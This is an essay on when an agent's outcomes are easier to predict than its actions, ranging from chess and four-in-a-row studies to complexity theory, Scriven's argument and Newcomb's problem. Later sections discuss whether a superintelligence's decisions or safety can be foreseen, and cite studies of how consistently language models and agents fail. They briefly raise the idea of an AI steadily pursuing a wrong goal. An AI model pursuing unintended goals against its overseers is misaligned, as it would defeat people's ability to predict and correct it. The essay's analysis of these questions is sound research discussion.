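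Carlson repeated the experiment with Go. Search made almost no difference to forecasts of strong amateurs' moves, but it improved forecasts of professionals' moves. The improvement was about the same for games from 2025 as for games from 2014 and 2015, before professionals could study with superhuman programs. So the professionals were probably not just repeating moves they had learned from a computer.

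### Four-in-a-row

Chess is so complicated that researchers struggle to work out how far ahead a player is looking. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions, so nobody can play it from memory.

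Their model of a human player works much like Shannon's chess machine. It scores a position by counting patterns, such as unfinished rows, and then looks ahead along whichever line currently seems best for both sides. It is more human because it also discards moves that look bad at first sight, adds random error to its scores, and sometimes overlooks a pattern, as a person does when their attention lapses.

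The researchers had 40 people play one another without a time limit, and fitted the model to each person separately. The model predicted 40.8 percent of the moves they had held back for testing. A random guess would be right 1 time in 36 on an empty board and 1 time in 18 on a half-full one. The model predicted moves better than a perfect player that picks at random among equally good moves. Its predictions got worse when the researchers removed either the lookahead or the lapses of attention from it.

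To study expertise, the researchers had 30 people play against computer opponents over five sessions. In the last session, the model best fitted the players' moves when it looked about one move further ahead than in the first session, and the players overlooked fewer patterns. The researchers attributed 36 points of the players' 90-point rating gain to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. They found the same two changes in 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game over each user's first 100 games.

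In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, their estimated planning depth increased, but they did not play any better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

The estimates of four to six moves ahead are probably too high. Van Opheusden and colleagues note that the later moves in a plan are only loosely worked out, and that their model often keeps searching after its decision is settled. A version that stops earlier gives lower figures, although depth still increases with experience. The estimates also describe people who already know the game. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* uses a version of this model that searches about five moves deep to represent experts, and contrasts it with a simpler model that searches fewer moves ahead.

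A more general reason for caution is that nobody can observe planning directly, so researchers mostly infer it from how well a model predicts people's choices (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*). The four-in-a-row study had some independent evidence, though. The squares the model examined in its search tended to be the ones people looked at, and positions that needed a larger search tended to take people longer.

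A score of 40.8 percent could mean that the model is poor or that people are erratic. To find out which, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma trained neural networks on 10,874,547 games from the mobile version (*Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, 2023). Unlike the planning model, the networks had no built-in theory of how people think. The researchers made the networks larger until the predictions stopped improving, and the best one predicted 41.71 percent of moves.

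The two scores differ only slightly, but they aren't directly comparable, because they come from different players and the planning model was fitted to each person individually while the network covered everyone at once. When Kuperwajs and colleagues fitted a single planning model to the mobile games, the network gave the moves people played a probability about 35 percent higher on average than the planning model did. So the planning model had missed some regularities in how people play. The additions they tested in the planning model, such as a habit in opening moves and a separate weighting for defence, closed only a small part of the gap.

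The plateau near 42 percent suggests that most of the remaining errors come from people's inconsistency. The true limit on accuracy may be somewhat higher, because the networks received only the current board, without information about who was playing or what had happened earlier. As in chess, the networks predicted stronger players better than weaker ones, and later moves better than early ones.

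In both games, the players who are easier to predict also tend to look further ahead. But experienced four-in-a-row players make fewer careless mistakes, which alone would make them more consistent, so lookahead is not the only possible reason they are easier to predict.

### Ten moves in a row

A predictor that gets most single moves right will still almost never get a long sequence right. If Maia-3 has a 57.1 percent chance of predicting each move correctly and its errors are independent, it has a 33 percent chance of predicting the next two moves correctly, a 6 percent chance for the next five, and about a 0.4 percent chance (0.571^10) for the next ten, five by each player.

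An observer who forecasts ten moves one at a time, seeing each move before forecasting the next, can recover from mistakes and will get between five and six right on average. If the observer has to forecast all ten in advance, the forecasts after the first mistake are for positions that may never arise. Predicting who will win doesn't require forecasting the individual moves.

Independence is only a rough assumption, because some positions are much easier to predict than others, and the easy ones tend to cluster. A series of checks or exchanges may leave each player with one sensible move at a time, while a quiet position may offer ten. Suppose half of all ten-move stretches are easy, with an 80 percent chance of predicting each move, and the other half are hard, with a 34.2 percent chance. The average is still 57.1 percent, but the chance of predicting a whole stretch correctly is about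 5.4 percent, nearly 15 times the chance under independence. Almost all of those successes come from the easy stretches.

If easy and hard positions instead alternate within every stretch, the average per move is again 57.1 percent, but the chance of predicting all ten moves falls to 0.15 percent.

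## Why can an outcome be easier to foresee than the moves that lead to it?

In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines himself as a weak chess player watching Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, play an ordinary grandmaster. He can guess either player's next move only by looking for the best move he can find himself, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both. His belief that Kasparov is the better player doesn't change these guesses, but it does lead him to expect Kasparov to win.

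In his other example, a local friend drives a passenger to the airport in a city the passenger doesn't know. At each junction, the passenger has no idea whether the friend will turn left, turn right or go straight on, but is confident that they will reach the airport. The passenger would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and had to take different roads.

We can also skip the steps in between when predicting a coin that turns over once a minute. If it shows heads now, it will show heads again after a hundred minutes, and the same rule gives the right answer for minute 37. The passenger's reasoning, by contrast, predicts the end of the trip but none of the turns along the way. The passenger doesn't need to know the roads, but the reasoning relies on the friend wanting the passenger to catch the flight, being able to plan a route and knowing the city well enough.

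### The explanation from control theory

A reader commenting on *Belief in Intelligence* compared skilled agents to a thermostat and argued that it isn't strange for an outcome to be easier to foresee than the moves that lead to it. Such cases are common in control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with thermostats and autopilots. The result is predictable because the system adjusts its actions to produce it.

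Suppose a room loses 0.2 kW of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. To keep the room at 20°C, a heater must supply 3 kW when it is 5°C outside (0.2 × 15) and 5 kW when it is −5°C (0.2 × 25). Someone who doesn't know the weather can forecast the room's temperature but not the heater's output.

A heater that always supplies 3 kW has a perfectly predictable output, but the room will be at 20°C when it is 5°C outside and at only 10°C when it is −5°C. Someone who is unsure of the weather will therefore be unsure of the room's temperature. If a thermostat controls the heater, they will instead be unsure how much heat it will supply.

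This works only while the heater is powerful enough. If it can supply at most 5 kW and the outside temperature drops to −10°C, it will run at full power and the room will settle at 15°C. In very cold weather, an observer can therefore forecast the heater's output exactly, but the room's temperature depends on the weather again.

The same reader gave an everyday example. Several people had announced online that they would attend a meeting on Saturday. The reader predicted that most of them would be there, without knowing where they would start from or how they would travel.

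The thermostat comparison fits the airport drive better than the chess game. Anyone who knows the weather can calculate the heater's output, and a passenger with a map and a traffic report could probably name most of the turns. But a weak chess player, who can see the whole board and so has the same information about the position as Kasparov, lacks the ability to predict Kasparov's move.

### Vinge's Principle

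Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, never wrote what he called the "important" story, about the first human with artificially increased intelligence. He once tried something similar, and Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his recollection that the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do.

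*Vinge's Principle*, an article in the former online encyclopedia Arbital, claims that where perfect play is out of reach, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move themselves. Its programmers knew that it would try to win, but they couldn't predict its exact moves without using a machine or spending an impossibly long time working through its calculations by hand.

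This argument rules out only a complete forecast. A weaker player may still predict most of the moves. For example, someone who predicts each of Deep Blue's moves with 95 percent accuracy will miss two moves on average in a game of 40. If playing one of those two wrong predictions would usually lose the game, the forecaster would still be a much weaker player than Deep Blue.

A player also can't always predict an opponent of equal strength, because the two may prefer different moves when several are equally good. Weak players can be hard to predict because they are erratic. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that a program may surprise people by considering options they tend to overlook, even if it is less competent overall. Failing to predict an agent is therefore not a good reason to conclude that it is clever.

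### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Uncertainty about a stronger player's moves differs from uncertainty about a random player's moves, even when the probabilities are the same. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. In each position, a forecaster writes down a probability for every move the chess program Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. The forecaster therefore has the same forecast for both programs' next move, but should expect RandomBlue to play much worse.

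Suppose Deep Blue can either make an ordinary move, which gives it a 60 percent chance of winning, or sacrifice its queen. The forecaster can't calculate whether the sacrifice works, but thinks it has a 10 percent chance of being brilliant and a 90 percent chance of being a blunder. Deep Blue would have a 90 percent chance of winning after a brilliant sacrifice and a 20 percent chance after a blunder. Deep Blue can calculate which it is and will sacrifice only if the move is brilliant, so the forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will sacrifice.

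If RandomBlue replaces Deep Blue for this one move, it also sacrifices the queen 10 percent of the time, but its choice doesn't depend on whether the sacrifice works.

| | Deep Blue chooses | RandomBlue chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sacrifice | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of winning, before the move | 63% | 57% |
| Chance of winning, after the ordinary move | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of winning, after the sacrifice | 90% | 27% |

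If Deep Blue gives up its queen, the forecaster learns that the sacrifice works, which is bad for the opponent. But the forecaster learns nothing about the sacrifice if RandomBlue makes it. It is still probably a blunder, so the opponent should be pleased.

The move probabilities leave out the connection between Deep Blue's choice and the move's quality. The gap exists only because the forecaster can't calculate far enough. A forecaster who could work out whether the sacrifice was sound would be certain of Deep Blue's move, and RandomBlue would then always make that move too.

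One random move lowers the chance of winning by only six percentage points here, but if RandomBlue chooses every move, its mistakes add up. In the extreme case, a forecaster who knows nothing about chess gives each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5 percent. This forecast is perfectly calibrated, but RandomBlue would move completely at random if it used it.

### The pinball objection

Another reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that an outcome can be easier to foresee than the path to it even when no intelligence is involved. Nobody can calculate how a pinball will bounce off all the bumpers, but everyone knows that gravity will bring it to the hole at the bottom.

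One reply was that the pinball is more like RandomBlue than like Deep Blue. Knowing how likely the ball is to go left or right at each bumper is enough for an observer to work out where it will end up, even if a random device chooses the direction each time. With Kasparov, the observer also has to know that he is trying to win.

Water won't climb a small rise, even if there is a long way down on the other side, and a ball that rolls into a dip stays there. A driver who finds the road to the airport closed can drive away from the airport for a while and still get there. An observer can therefore tell the driver from the water or the ball by putting an obstacle in the way. Unlike simple reaction, lookahead lets an agent reach the same result even when every direct step towards it fails.

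The objection is still correct that a predictable result alone does not prove intelligence. The result may be predictable because nearly every path leads to it, whoever or whatever chooses the path.

### How confident can the forecast be?

In chess, an observer's confidence should depend on how much better one player is than the other. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A player rated *d* points above the opponent has an expected score of

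1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

With a 400-point advantage, a player's expected score under the Elo formula is 1/1.1, or about 0.91 points per game. That could mean 91 wins and 9 losses in 100 games, or 82 wins and 18 draws. A 200-point advantage gives 0.76. The formula uses only the players' ratings, not the position, the opening or either player's style.

When one player is stronger, a longer match makes the winner easier to forecast, even though the full sequence of moves becomes harder to forecast. For example, if the stronger player has a 10 in 11 chance of winning each game and there are no draws, that player has about a 99.9 percent chance of winning a ten-game match.

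When the players are equally strong, each has an expected score of 0.5, so an observer who knows that both are brilliant and want to win still can't tell who is more likely to win. A forced recapture in such a game is much easier to foresee than the result. Even Deep Blue won its match narrowly, by 3.5 points to 2.5 according to *Chess and Informatics*. The Elo formula would predict that score for an advantage of only about 60 points. Six games are too few to measure the real difference, but someone who knew Deep Blue's goal still couldn't have been confident that it would win.

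### Unknown goals and side effects

The rules of chess define what Kasparov is trying to achieve. Outside chess, a forecaster often has to infer the goal, and a mistake about it can make the prediction badly wrong. If the friend secretly wants the passenger to stay another week, the friend's knowledge of the city makes the passenger less likely to reach the airport in time.

Arbital suggests looking at what an agent's earlier actions achieved. If one short description covers all the results, the agent may be aiming for what it describes, and an observer can expect a similar result next time. But the same results can fit several goals. A driver who has taken five guests to the airport may want them to catch their flights, or may like visiting someone who works there. Both goals support the same prediction until a guest asks to go somewhere else, such as the railway station.

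Even if the forecaster is right about the goal, they can infer little from it about side effects. The passenger expects to arrive, but doesn't know whether the friend will break the speed limit or take a toll road. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that there are countless ways to reach any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have other bad effects.

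How the forecaster describes the outcome also matters. A chess game has only three possible results, far fewer than the legal moves in a typical position, so the result is easier to guess. "Kasparov wins" covers a vast number of final positions, and predicting the exact one would be far harder than predicting the next move. But an observer also has to know something about the players to have a reason to expect Kasparov to win rather than his opponent, because the small number of results doesn't provide one.

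Vinge's Principle doesn't apply to small games that people have solved. As Arbital points out, anyone who has learned the basic strategy of tic-tac-toe can hold a perfect opponent to a draw. The result is easier to foresee than the opening move here too, but only because all nine opening moves lead to a draw under perfect play, not because one player is cleverer.

### Predicting superintelligence

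Arbital argues that people can be less certain of a cleverer agent's actions but more certain of the result. It therefore rejects Vinge's conclusion that creating greater-than-human intelligence would take the world beyond human understanding.

Yampolskiy offers a proof that people can't predict exactly what a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, will do. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition. Like the argument about Deep Blue, this proof doesn't rule out predicting many of the decisions, and Yampolskiy accepts that forecasts may do better than chance.

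He also concludes that AI can never be completely safe, but that requires a further argument. An engineer can guarantee that a heater will never supply more than 5 kW even if they can't forecast its output on any particular day. Whether anyone can give a similar guarantee for a superintelligence is a separate question from whether they can predict each of its decisions.

Yampolskiy quotes two people who disagreed with Vinge. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that people could still use the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that whoever creates the first superintelligence may determine its values, and that those values will determine what the world eventually looks like. Bostrom's forecast works like the passenger's and has the same weakness, since it requires knowing the system's goals and being confident that it will pursue them consistently.

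### Do language models make the same mistakes each time?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistently language models fail. They ran each model on the same task at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts. *Bias* is the part that stays the same, as when a model always chooses the same wrong answer. *Variance* is the part that changes from run to run. They call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*:

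error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. On tasks where the models reasoned for longer, variance made up a larger share of the error.

Models reason longer on harder questions, which could explain this result, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

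Giving a model more time to think doesn't necessarily make it less predictable. When the researchers raised the limit on reasoning, the models became more accurate, and all except Sonnet 4 made slightly more consistent errors. Perhaps some runs are long because the model has got into difficulty, and the difficulty rather than the length makes it less predictable. Combining several answers helped more. With o4-mini, averaging ten answers cut the variance to about a tenth.

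Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that a model can have high error-incoherence even if it rarely makes mistakes. For example, a model that chooses the right answer 90 percent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 10 percent has an error-incoherence of 0.9 when error is measured with a Brier score, as in one version of the method. A model that guesses at random among four answers scores only 0.5, although its answers are much harder to predict. In reply, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had studied only whether errors are consistent across runs. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether a capable model will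 reach its goal.

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, compare actions and results more directly. For *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six older models ten times each on 19 tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 out of 1. The details they entered, such as search terms, were less consistent, at 0.69, but these differences had no clear effect on success. Differences in the choice and order of tools did matter, with agents succeeding 90 percent of the time where the choice and order were most consistent and 61 percent elsewhere.

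*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) found a similar pattern in 8,000 runs on 200 questions. A model was right 82 to 87 percent of the time on questions where it followed at most two different sequences of actions, but only 41 to 65 percent of the time where it followed four or more.

This is consistent with the thermostat example because the variation has a different cause. The thermostat keeps the temperature steady by varying its output as the weather changes, and in the same weather it would always do the same thing. The agents in these experiments faced the same task each time, so the differences between their runs were not a response to outside events. Their variation is closer to RandomBlue's.

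The results of such agents can also be hard to predict. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and they often succeeded in one run and failed in another. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The measure of consistent results is strict enough that an agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36 on that task, while one that fails every time scores 1, the maximum.

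## How much computing does it take to predict an agent that computes?

The most reliable way to predict a computer program is to copy it and run the copy. A chess program's opponent could install the same program on a second computer, enter the position and see which move it makes. The opponent doesn't need to understand chess or know how the program works, and the method is as accurate for a strong program as for a weak one.

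The copy must receive everything that affects the original's choice, which may include earlier moves and the time left on the clock as well as the position. A program that searches until its time runs out will look further ahead on a faster computer, so a copy running on one may choose a different move unless it stops after the same number of steps as the original. If the program sometimes chooses at random, as Shannon suggested, the copy also needs the same random numbers. Most programs calculate these from a starting number, called a seed, which a predictor can copy. If the random numbers come from a physical process such as radioactive decay, nobody can know them in advance, and a predictor can only run the copy repeatedly to estimate how often the program makes each choice.

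The copy also has to finish before the agent acts. If it starts at the same moment on an identical computer, it will produce its answer only as the agent acts. On a computer twice as fast, it can predict a three-minute decision 90 seconds early.

Predicting later moves takes many more runs, because the program will respond to events that haven't happened yet. If an opponent has 30 possible moves, the predictor must run the copy 30 times to learn the program's reply to each. Predicting the program's next reply takes another 900 runs, and the one after that 27,000. Although the copy contains the program's whole policy, each run shows what the program does after only one sequence of moves.

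Nobody can copy a person in this way. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a predictor that simulates someone's thoughts, but describes the difficulties of building one as almost certainly insurmountable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the main problem is information. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he says that to predict Bob, Alice needs only a bit more computing power than he has, but she may be physically unable to find out enough about him.

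### When is there a shortcut?

A predictor can sometimes find out what an agent will do without repeating its calculations. In the race to 100, a player might search every continuation to find the winning move. An observer who knows that the winner always leaves a total one above a multiple of 11 can name the move at once.

Nim has a shortcut too. Players take turns removing as many objects as they like from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last object wins. The winning method is to write the pile sizes in binary, which uses only 0s and 1s, and leave an even number of 1s in every column. With piles of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd number of 1s, and the one winning move is to take two objects from the pile of 3, leaving 1, 4 and 5 (001, 100 and 101). The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel uses nim to show that a huge number of possible moves doesn't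 make a game hard, since even moderate-sized games of nim have more possible moves than chess.

In 1981, Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that no quick method exists for computing perfect play in chess if the board can be any size. A method is quick if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If the time grows as the cube, for example, doubling the size makes the calculation eight times as long. If the time doubles with every extra square, going from 64 squares to 128 makes the calculation 2^64 times as long.

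*Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey, describes Fraenkel and Lichtenstein's version of chess, in which each side has one king and the number of other pieces grows with the board. They proved that determining who can force checkmate from any given position is *EXPTIME-complete*. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A problem in this class is complete if a quick method for it would provide a quick method for all the others. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no quick method, so this chess problem has none either.

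The easy half of the proof is showing that brute force solves chess in exponential time, as *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) points out. Each square is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so an ordinary board has at most 13^64, or about 10^71, arrangements. A computer could in principle label them all by working back from the checkmates, as in the proof of Zermelo's theorem. On a 16-by-16 board, the limit rises to about 10^285.

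For the other half, Fraenkel and Lichtenstein used chess pieces to represent a game about logical formulas that other researchers had already proved this hard. In the formula game, two players take turns switching variables between true and false. Each player has a losing formula and loses if it is true after their own move. On the chessboard, the positions of queens record which variables are true, and walls of blocked pieces limit where the queens can go. When Black's losing formula is true, a white queen can get through and checkmate the black king. White can therefore force a win exactly when the first player can force a win in the formula game.

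Games can be this hard because they can imitate computers. Levin (2020), in *Fundamentals of Computing*, gives the example of Linear Chess, in which two armies fill a single row and fight where they meet. Levin shows that a fast way to solve this game would also solve the Halting Game, whose winner depends on whether a computer program stops within an exponentially long time. Predicting the winner of such a game requires predicting what the program will do.

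### What the chess result leaves open

The theorem is about what happens as boards get larger, so it doesn't directly apply to the ordinary 8 by 8 board. Even on a large board, it implies only that some positions are hard. A checkmate in one move is easy to spot, and the proof uses elaborate positions that are unlikely to arise in normal play.

The computing needed also depends on the rules. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History is Complete* (2026) collects results for different versions of chess. If the game ends in a draw after a number of moves that grows only as a power of the board size, chess is PSPACE-complete. The memory needed to solve it then also grows only as a power of the board size, and the proof that chess needs exponential time no longer applies. If players may never repeat a position, chess is EXPSPACE-complete, so even the memory needed grows exponentially.

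Mathematicians disagree about which version is natural. *Chess God's number grows exponentially* (2014) proves that getting from one position to another on a large board can take exponentially many moves. This isn't true if the game must stop after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, but the paper argues that such a cut-off is artificial, because the fifty-move rule lets players continue if neither wants a draw.

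The theorem is also about perfect play, while most predictors face players who are far from perfect. A program that runs for three minutes may miss the best move in a hard position, but a copy will miss it too. The difficulty of a game therefore limits how well an agent can play, but it doesn't make the agent's mistakes hard to predict for someone with a copy.

### An agent that runs its own predictor

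Suppose a predictor can examine any agent's program and predict within one minute whether the agent will go left or right. Anyone who has the predictor's code can build an agent that it will predict wrongly. The agent carries a copy of the predictor and a copy of its own program. It runs the predictor on itself and goes in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

The agent needs slightly more than a minute, because it has to run the predictor and then reverse the answer. If it has to move after 50 seconds, the prediction isn't ready and the agent can't reverse it. A second predictor that has two minutes can forecast the agent's move correctly by running the agent until it reverses the first predictor's answer. But an agent with slightly more than two minutes can defeat the second predictor in the same way.

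This is a *diagonal argument*, named after a proof in which Georg Cantor changed every entry on the diagonal of an infinite table. Alan Turing used the same idea to prove that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop.

When programs have a time limit, the argument leads to the *time hierarchy theorem*. Aaronson's example is programs that take n² steps on an input of size n. No predictor can simulate all of them in significantly fewer than n² steps, but one that takes n^2.0001 steps can. For n = 1,000, that is about 1,000,700 steps instead of 1,000,000. The theorem ignores constant factors, so a real simulator might take several times as long. A predictor that works for every agent therefore needs about as much computing as the agents themselves, and slightly more is enough.

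This is another worst-case result. For every predictor that is too fast, there is some agent it gets wrong, but it may be right about nearly all the others. For example, an agent that always goes left is easy to predict, however long it computes before moving.

### Scriven's argument

The philosopher Michael Scriven used a similar idea to argue that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, starts with a driver whose insurer refuses to cover collisions. The refusal reveals that the insurer expects another accident, so the driver takes more care and proves the insurer wrong. Scriven then asks what happens if the predictor reveals nothing but the agent can work out the prediction anyway. His argument requires three conditions:

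1. The agent chooses rationally between two or more actions, is able to take any of them and must take one.
2. The agent is counterpredictive, which means that surprising the predictor is worth more than the difference between the best and the worst action.
3. The agent knows all the information the predictor uses, and can work out what it implies before having to choose.

For the second condition, suppose one action is worth $10, another is worth $4, and surprising the predictor is worth an extra $7. An agent that expects the predictor to forecast the $10 action will take the $4 action instead and get $11 in total.

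The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the predictor can correctly infer from its information that the agent will take a certain action. The agent has the same information and can make the same inference, so it knows what the predictor expects. By the second condition, it prefers to do something else. The prediction is then false, which contradicts the assumption that it was correct. The predictor's information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none at all.

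Reversing its forecast doesn't help the predictor, because the agent can follow that reasoning too and will do the opposite of whatever the predictor finally forecasts.

Scriven distinguishes avoiding a forecast from choosing at random. With two actions to choose from, an agent that tosses a coin still gives the predictor a 1 in 2 chance of guessing correctly, while an agent that works out the forecast and avoids it surprises the predictor every time. The advantage of avoiding the forecast shrinks as the number of actions grows, because a random choice becomes harder to guess. With ten actions, avoiding the forecast raises the chance of surprise only from 90 to 100 percent.

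Some readers objected that a person might be unable to defy a correct prediction. Scriven proposed a test in which someone repeatedly announces whether a person will turn his head left or right, and the person does the opposite. Each announcement has at least a 1 in 2 chance of matching an all-knowing predictor's. After ten rounds, the chance that none matched is less than 1 in 1,000, so Scriven concludes that knowing the correct prediction would not have stopped the person from defying it.

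The agent may also want to defy a third person who is watching. If it has only two actions, it cannot defy two people who expect different actions. Scriven says an agent with n actions can be sure of defying at most n − 1 predictors.

The predictor can also win if the agent is wrong about what the predictor knows. Scriven notes that this advantage may not last, since the agent may realise its mistake once the predictor acts on the forecast. He advises a predictor with secret information to save it until there is a lot to gain.

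### Can both sides finish their calculations?

The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's proof has a hidden premise. Scriven requires the counterpredictive agent, which they call the *avoider*, to have enough computing to work out the prediction. But the predictor must also have enough computing to make a proper prediction, or its failure shows only that it was too weak. Scriven therefore has to assume that both can have enough at the same time. Lewis and Richardson call this the *Compatibility Premise* and see no reason to believe it.

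The amount of computing each side needs depends on how much the other has. Suppose each can find out what the other will do only by repeating the other's whole calculation and then taking at least one more step. If the avoider takes 1,000 steps, the predictor needs at least 1,001. But to work out the forecast of a predictor that takes 1,001 steps, the avoider needs at least 1,002. For both to succeed, each would have to take more steps than the other, which is impossible.

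If only the predictor finishes its computation, the avoider never learns the forecast and the forecast is correct. If the predictor doesn't finish, it has to guess. Scriven needs a case where both finish, and Lewis and Richardson take his argument as proof that no such case exists.

They distinguish two claims that are easy to confuse:

- For every possible predictor, there is some possible avoider that it cannot predict.
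- There is some possible avoider that no possible predictor can predict.

Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there is an avoider who can escape it, and the diagonal argument also supports this. It doesn't follow that a single avoider can escape every predictor, which is the claim Scriven wants. Every whole number has a larger one, but that doesn't mean some number is larger than all of them. Leaving chance aside, nobody has shown that an avoider who has to work out the forecast can escape every predictor.

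Scriven could instead imagine an avoider who may calculate for as long as necessary before choosing. No predictor with a fixed limit could predict this avoider. But if an avoider can calculate without limit, so can a predictor. If one of them finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. So the premise is false only if both calculate forever, and Lewis and Richardson don't accept that anyone could do that even in principle.

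### The box with two lights

An agent that hears a forecast of its action needs very little computation to defy it. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box that flashes green if someone enters the prediction "red", and red if they enter "green". A predictor that has to enter its honest prediction will always be wrong, however much time, information and computing power it has.

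But the box is very easy to predict if the predictor keeps its prediction private. *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens, 2022) points out that a machine can calculate the right answer and store it in memory, but cannot reveal it to the box without making it false. Ismael's box therefore defeats every predictor that must truthfully tell it the prediction, which is much less than Scriven wanted to show.

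With some other agents, a predictor can reveal its forecast and still be right. If an agent always goes the way it is told it will go, a prediction of either "left" or "right" will be correct once the agent hears it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that the predictor can then control the agent by choosing which prediction to share.

Philosophers have found the box puzzling because of a claim Pierre-Simon Laplace made in 1814. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the complete state of the universe at one time fixes everything that happens later. Laplace concluded that an intelligence that knew this state and the laws, and could do the calculations, would know the whole future. Such an intelligence should be able to predict which light will flash, but it will be wrong if it has to enter its prediction into the box.

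In 2010, Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers argued that a predictor's success can depend on whether it is inside or outside the universe it predicts. An outside predictor can calculate that someone will enter "red" and that the box will flash green. Its prediction is not an event in that universe, so the box cannot react to it. An inside predictor's entry helps to cause the flash. The entry is correct only if it matches the colour of the light, and the box ensures that it doesn't.

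Rummens now suspects that philosophers should drop the idea of an outside predictor, because nobody has defined what something outside the universe could do. He still disagrees with another philosopher, Victor Gijsbers, who holds that every version of the paradox comes from undecidability, the kind of limit Turing discovered. Rummens argues that in some versions everyone can work out exactly what will happen, but the predictor still can't give a correct answer.

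### What could an inside predictor know?

Ismael argues that determinism doesn't guarantee that anyone inside the universe can predict everything in it, because nobody inside can have all the necessary information. In Newton's physics, however many objects a predictor knows about, it must also know that there are no others whose forces would change the result. In Einstein's special relativity, nothing travels faster than light. If the box flashes one second after the prediction, light can travel about 300,000 kilometres in that time, so something almost that far away could still affect the box, even though no information about it had reached the predictor when the prediction was made.

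Ismael also argues that the prediction helps cause what it predicts. To calculate what the box will do, the predictor first has to know what it will enter, but that depends on the result. The physicist Seth Lloyd had argued that people can't generally know their own decisions without doing something at least as complex as making them. Ismael thinks a quicker method wouldn't help, because someone who learned their decision in advance could still do the opposite.

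In *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, Dorst objects that missing information can't be the full explanation, because the predictor might guess it. If the predictor guessed every missing fact correctly, knew the laws and calculated without mistakes, its forecast should be right, but the box would still make it wrong. Dorst also imagines a simple universe made of a grid of cells with clearly marked edges. An inhabitant could visit every cell and work out the complete state, and the same puzzle would arise.

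Dorst's solution is to treat the laws of nature as a summary of everything that ever happens, so that they depend partly on events that haven't happened yet. If the predictor enters a forecast and the box falsifies it, the "laws" that the predictor used were never the real ones, because the real summary has to include this failure. Dorst admits that this works only if the future doesn't exist yet. That view is unusual to combine with this account of laws, and it may conflict with relativity.

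A predictor that calculates step by step has a simpler problem, even if it guesses all the facts correctly. The complete state of the universe includes the predictor, so it has to calculate its own progress too. To find out what it will enter into the box, it would have to reach the end of the calculation before it got there. Dorst avoids this only by supposing that the predictor can complete the calculation.

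Syrakos (2024), however, argues in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* that the box has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. The philosophers disagree about why the honest predictor fails, but they all accept that it does. Someone who only wants a correct forecast can avoid this failure by not revealing the forecast to the box.

### When more computing makes an agent worse off

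Being able to work out what the predictor expects helps the agent in Scriven's argument but costs it nearly a million dollars in a variant of Newcomb's problem.

In the original problem, an agent can take one or both of two boxes. The first always contains $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a highly accurate predictor puts $1 million in the second box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to take both. Philosophers disagree about the right choice, because taking both always adds $1,000, but people who take only the second box usually end up with much more money. *When to take one box, when to take two* recommends taking only the second box if the predictor works by simulating the agent's thoughts.

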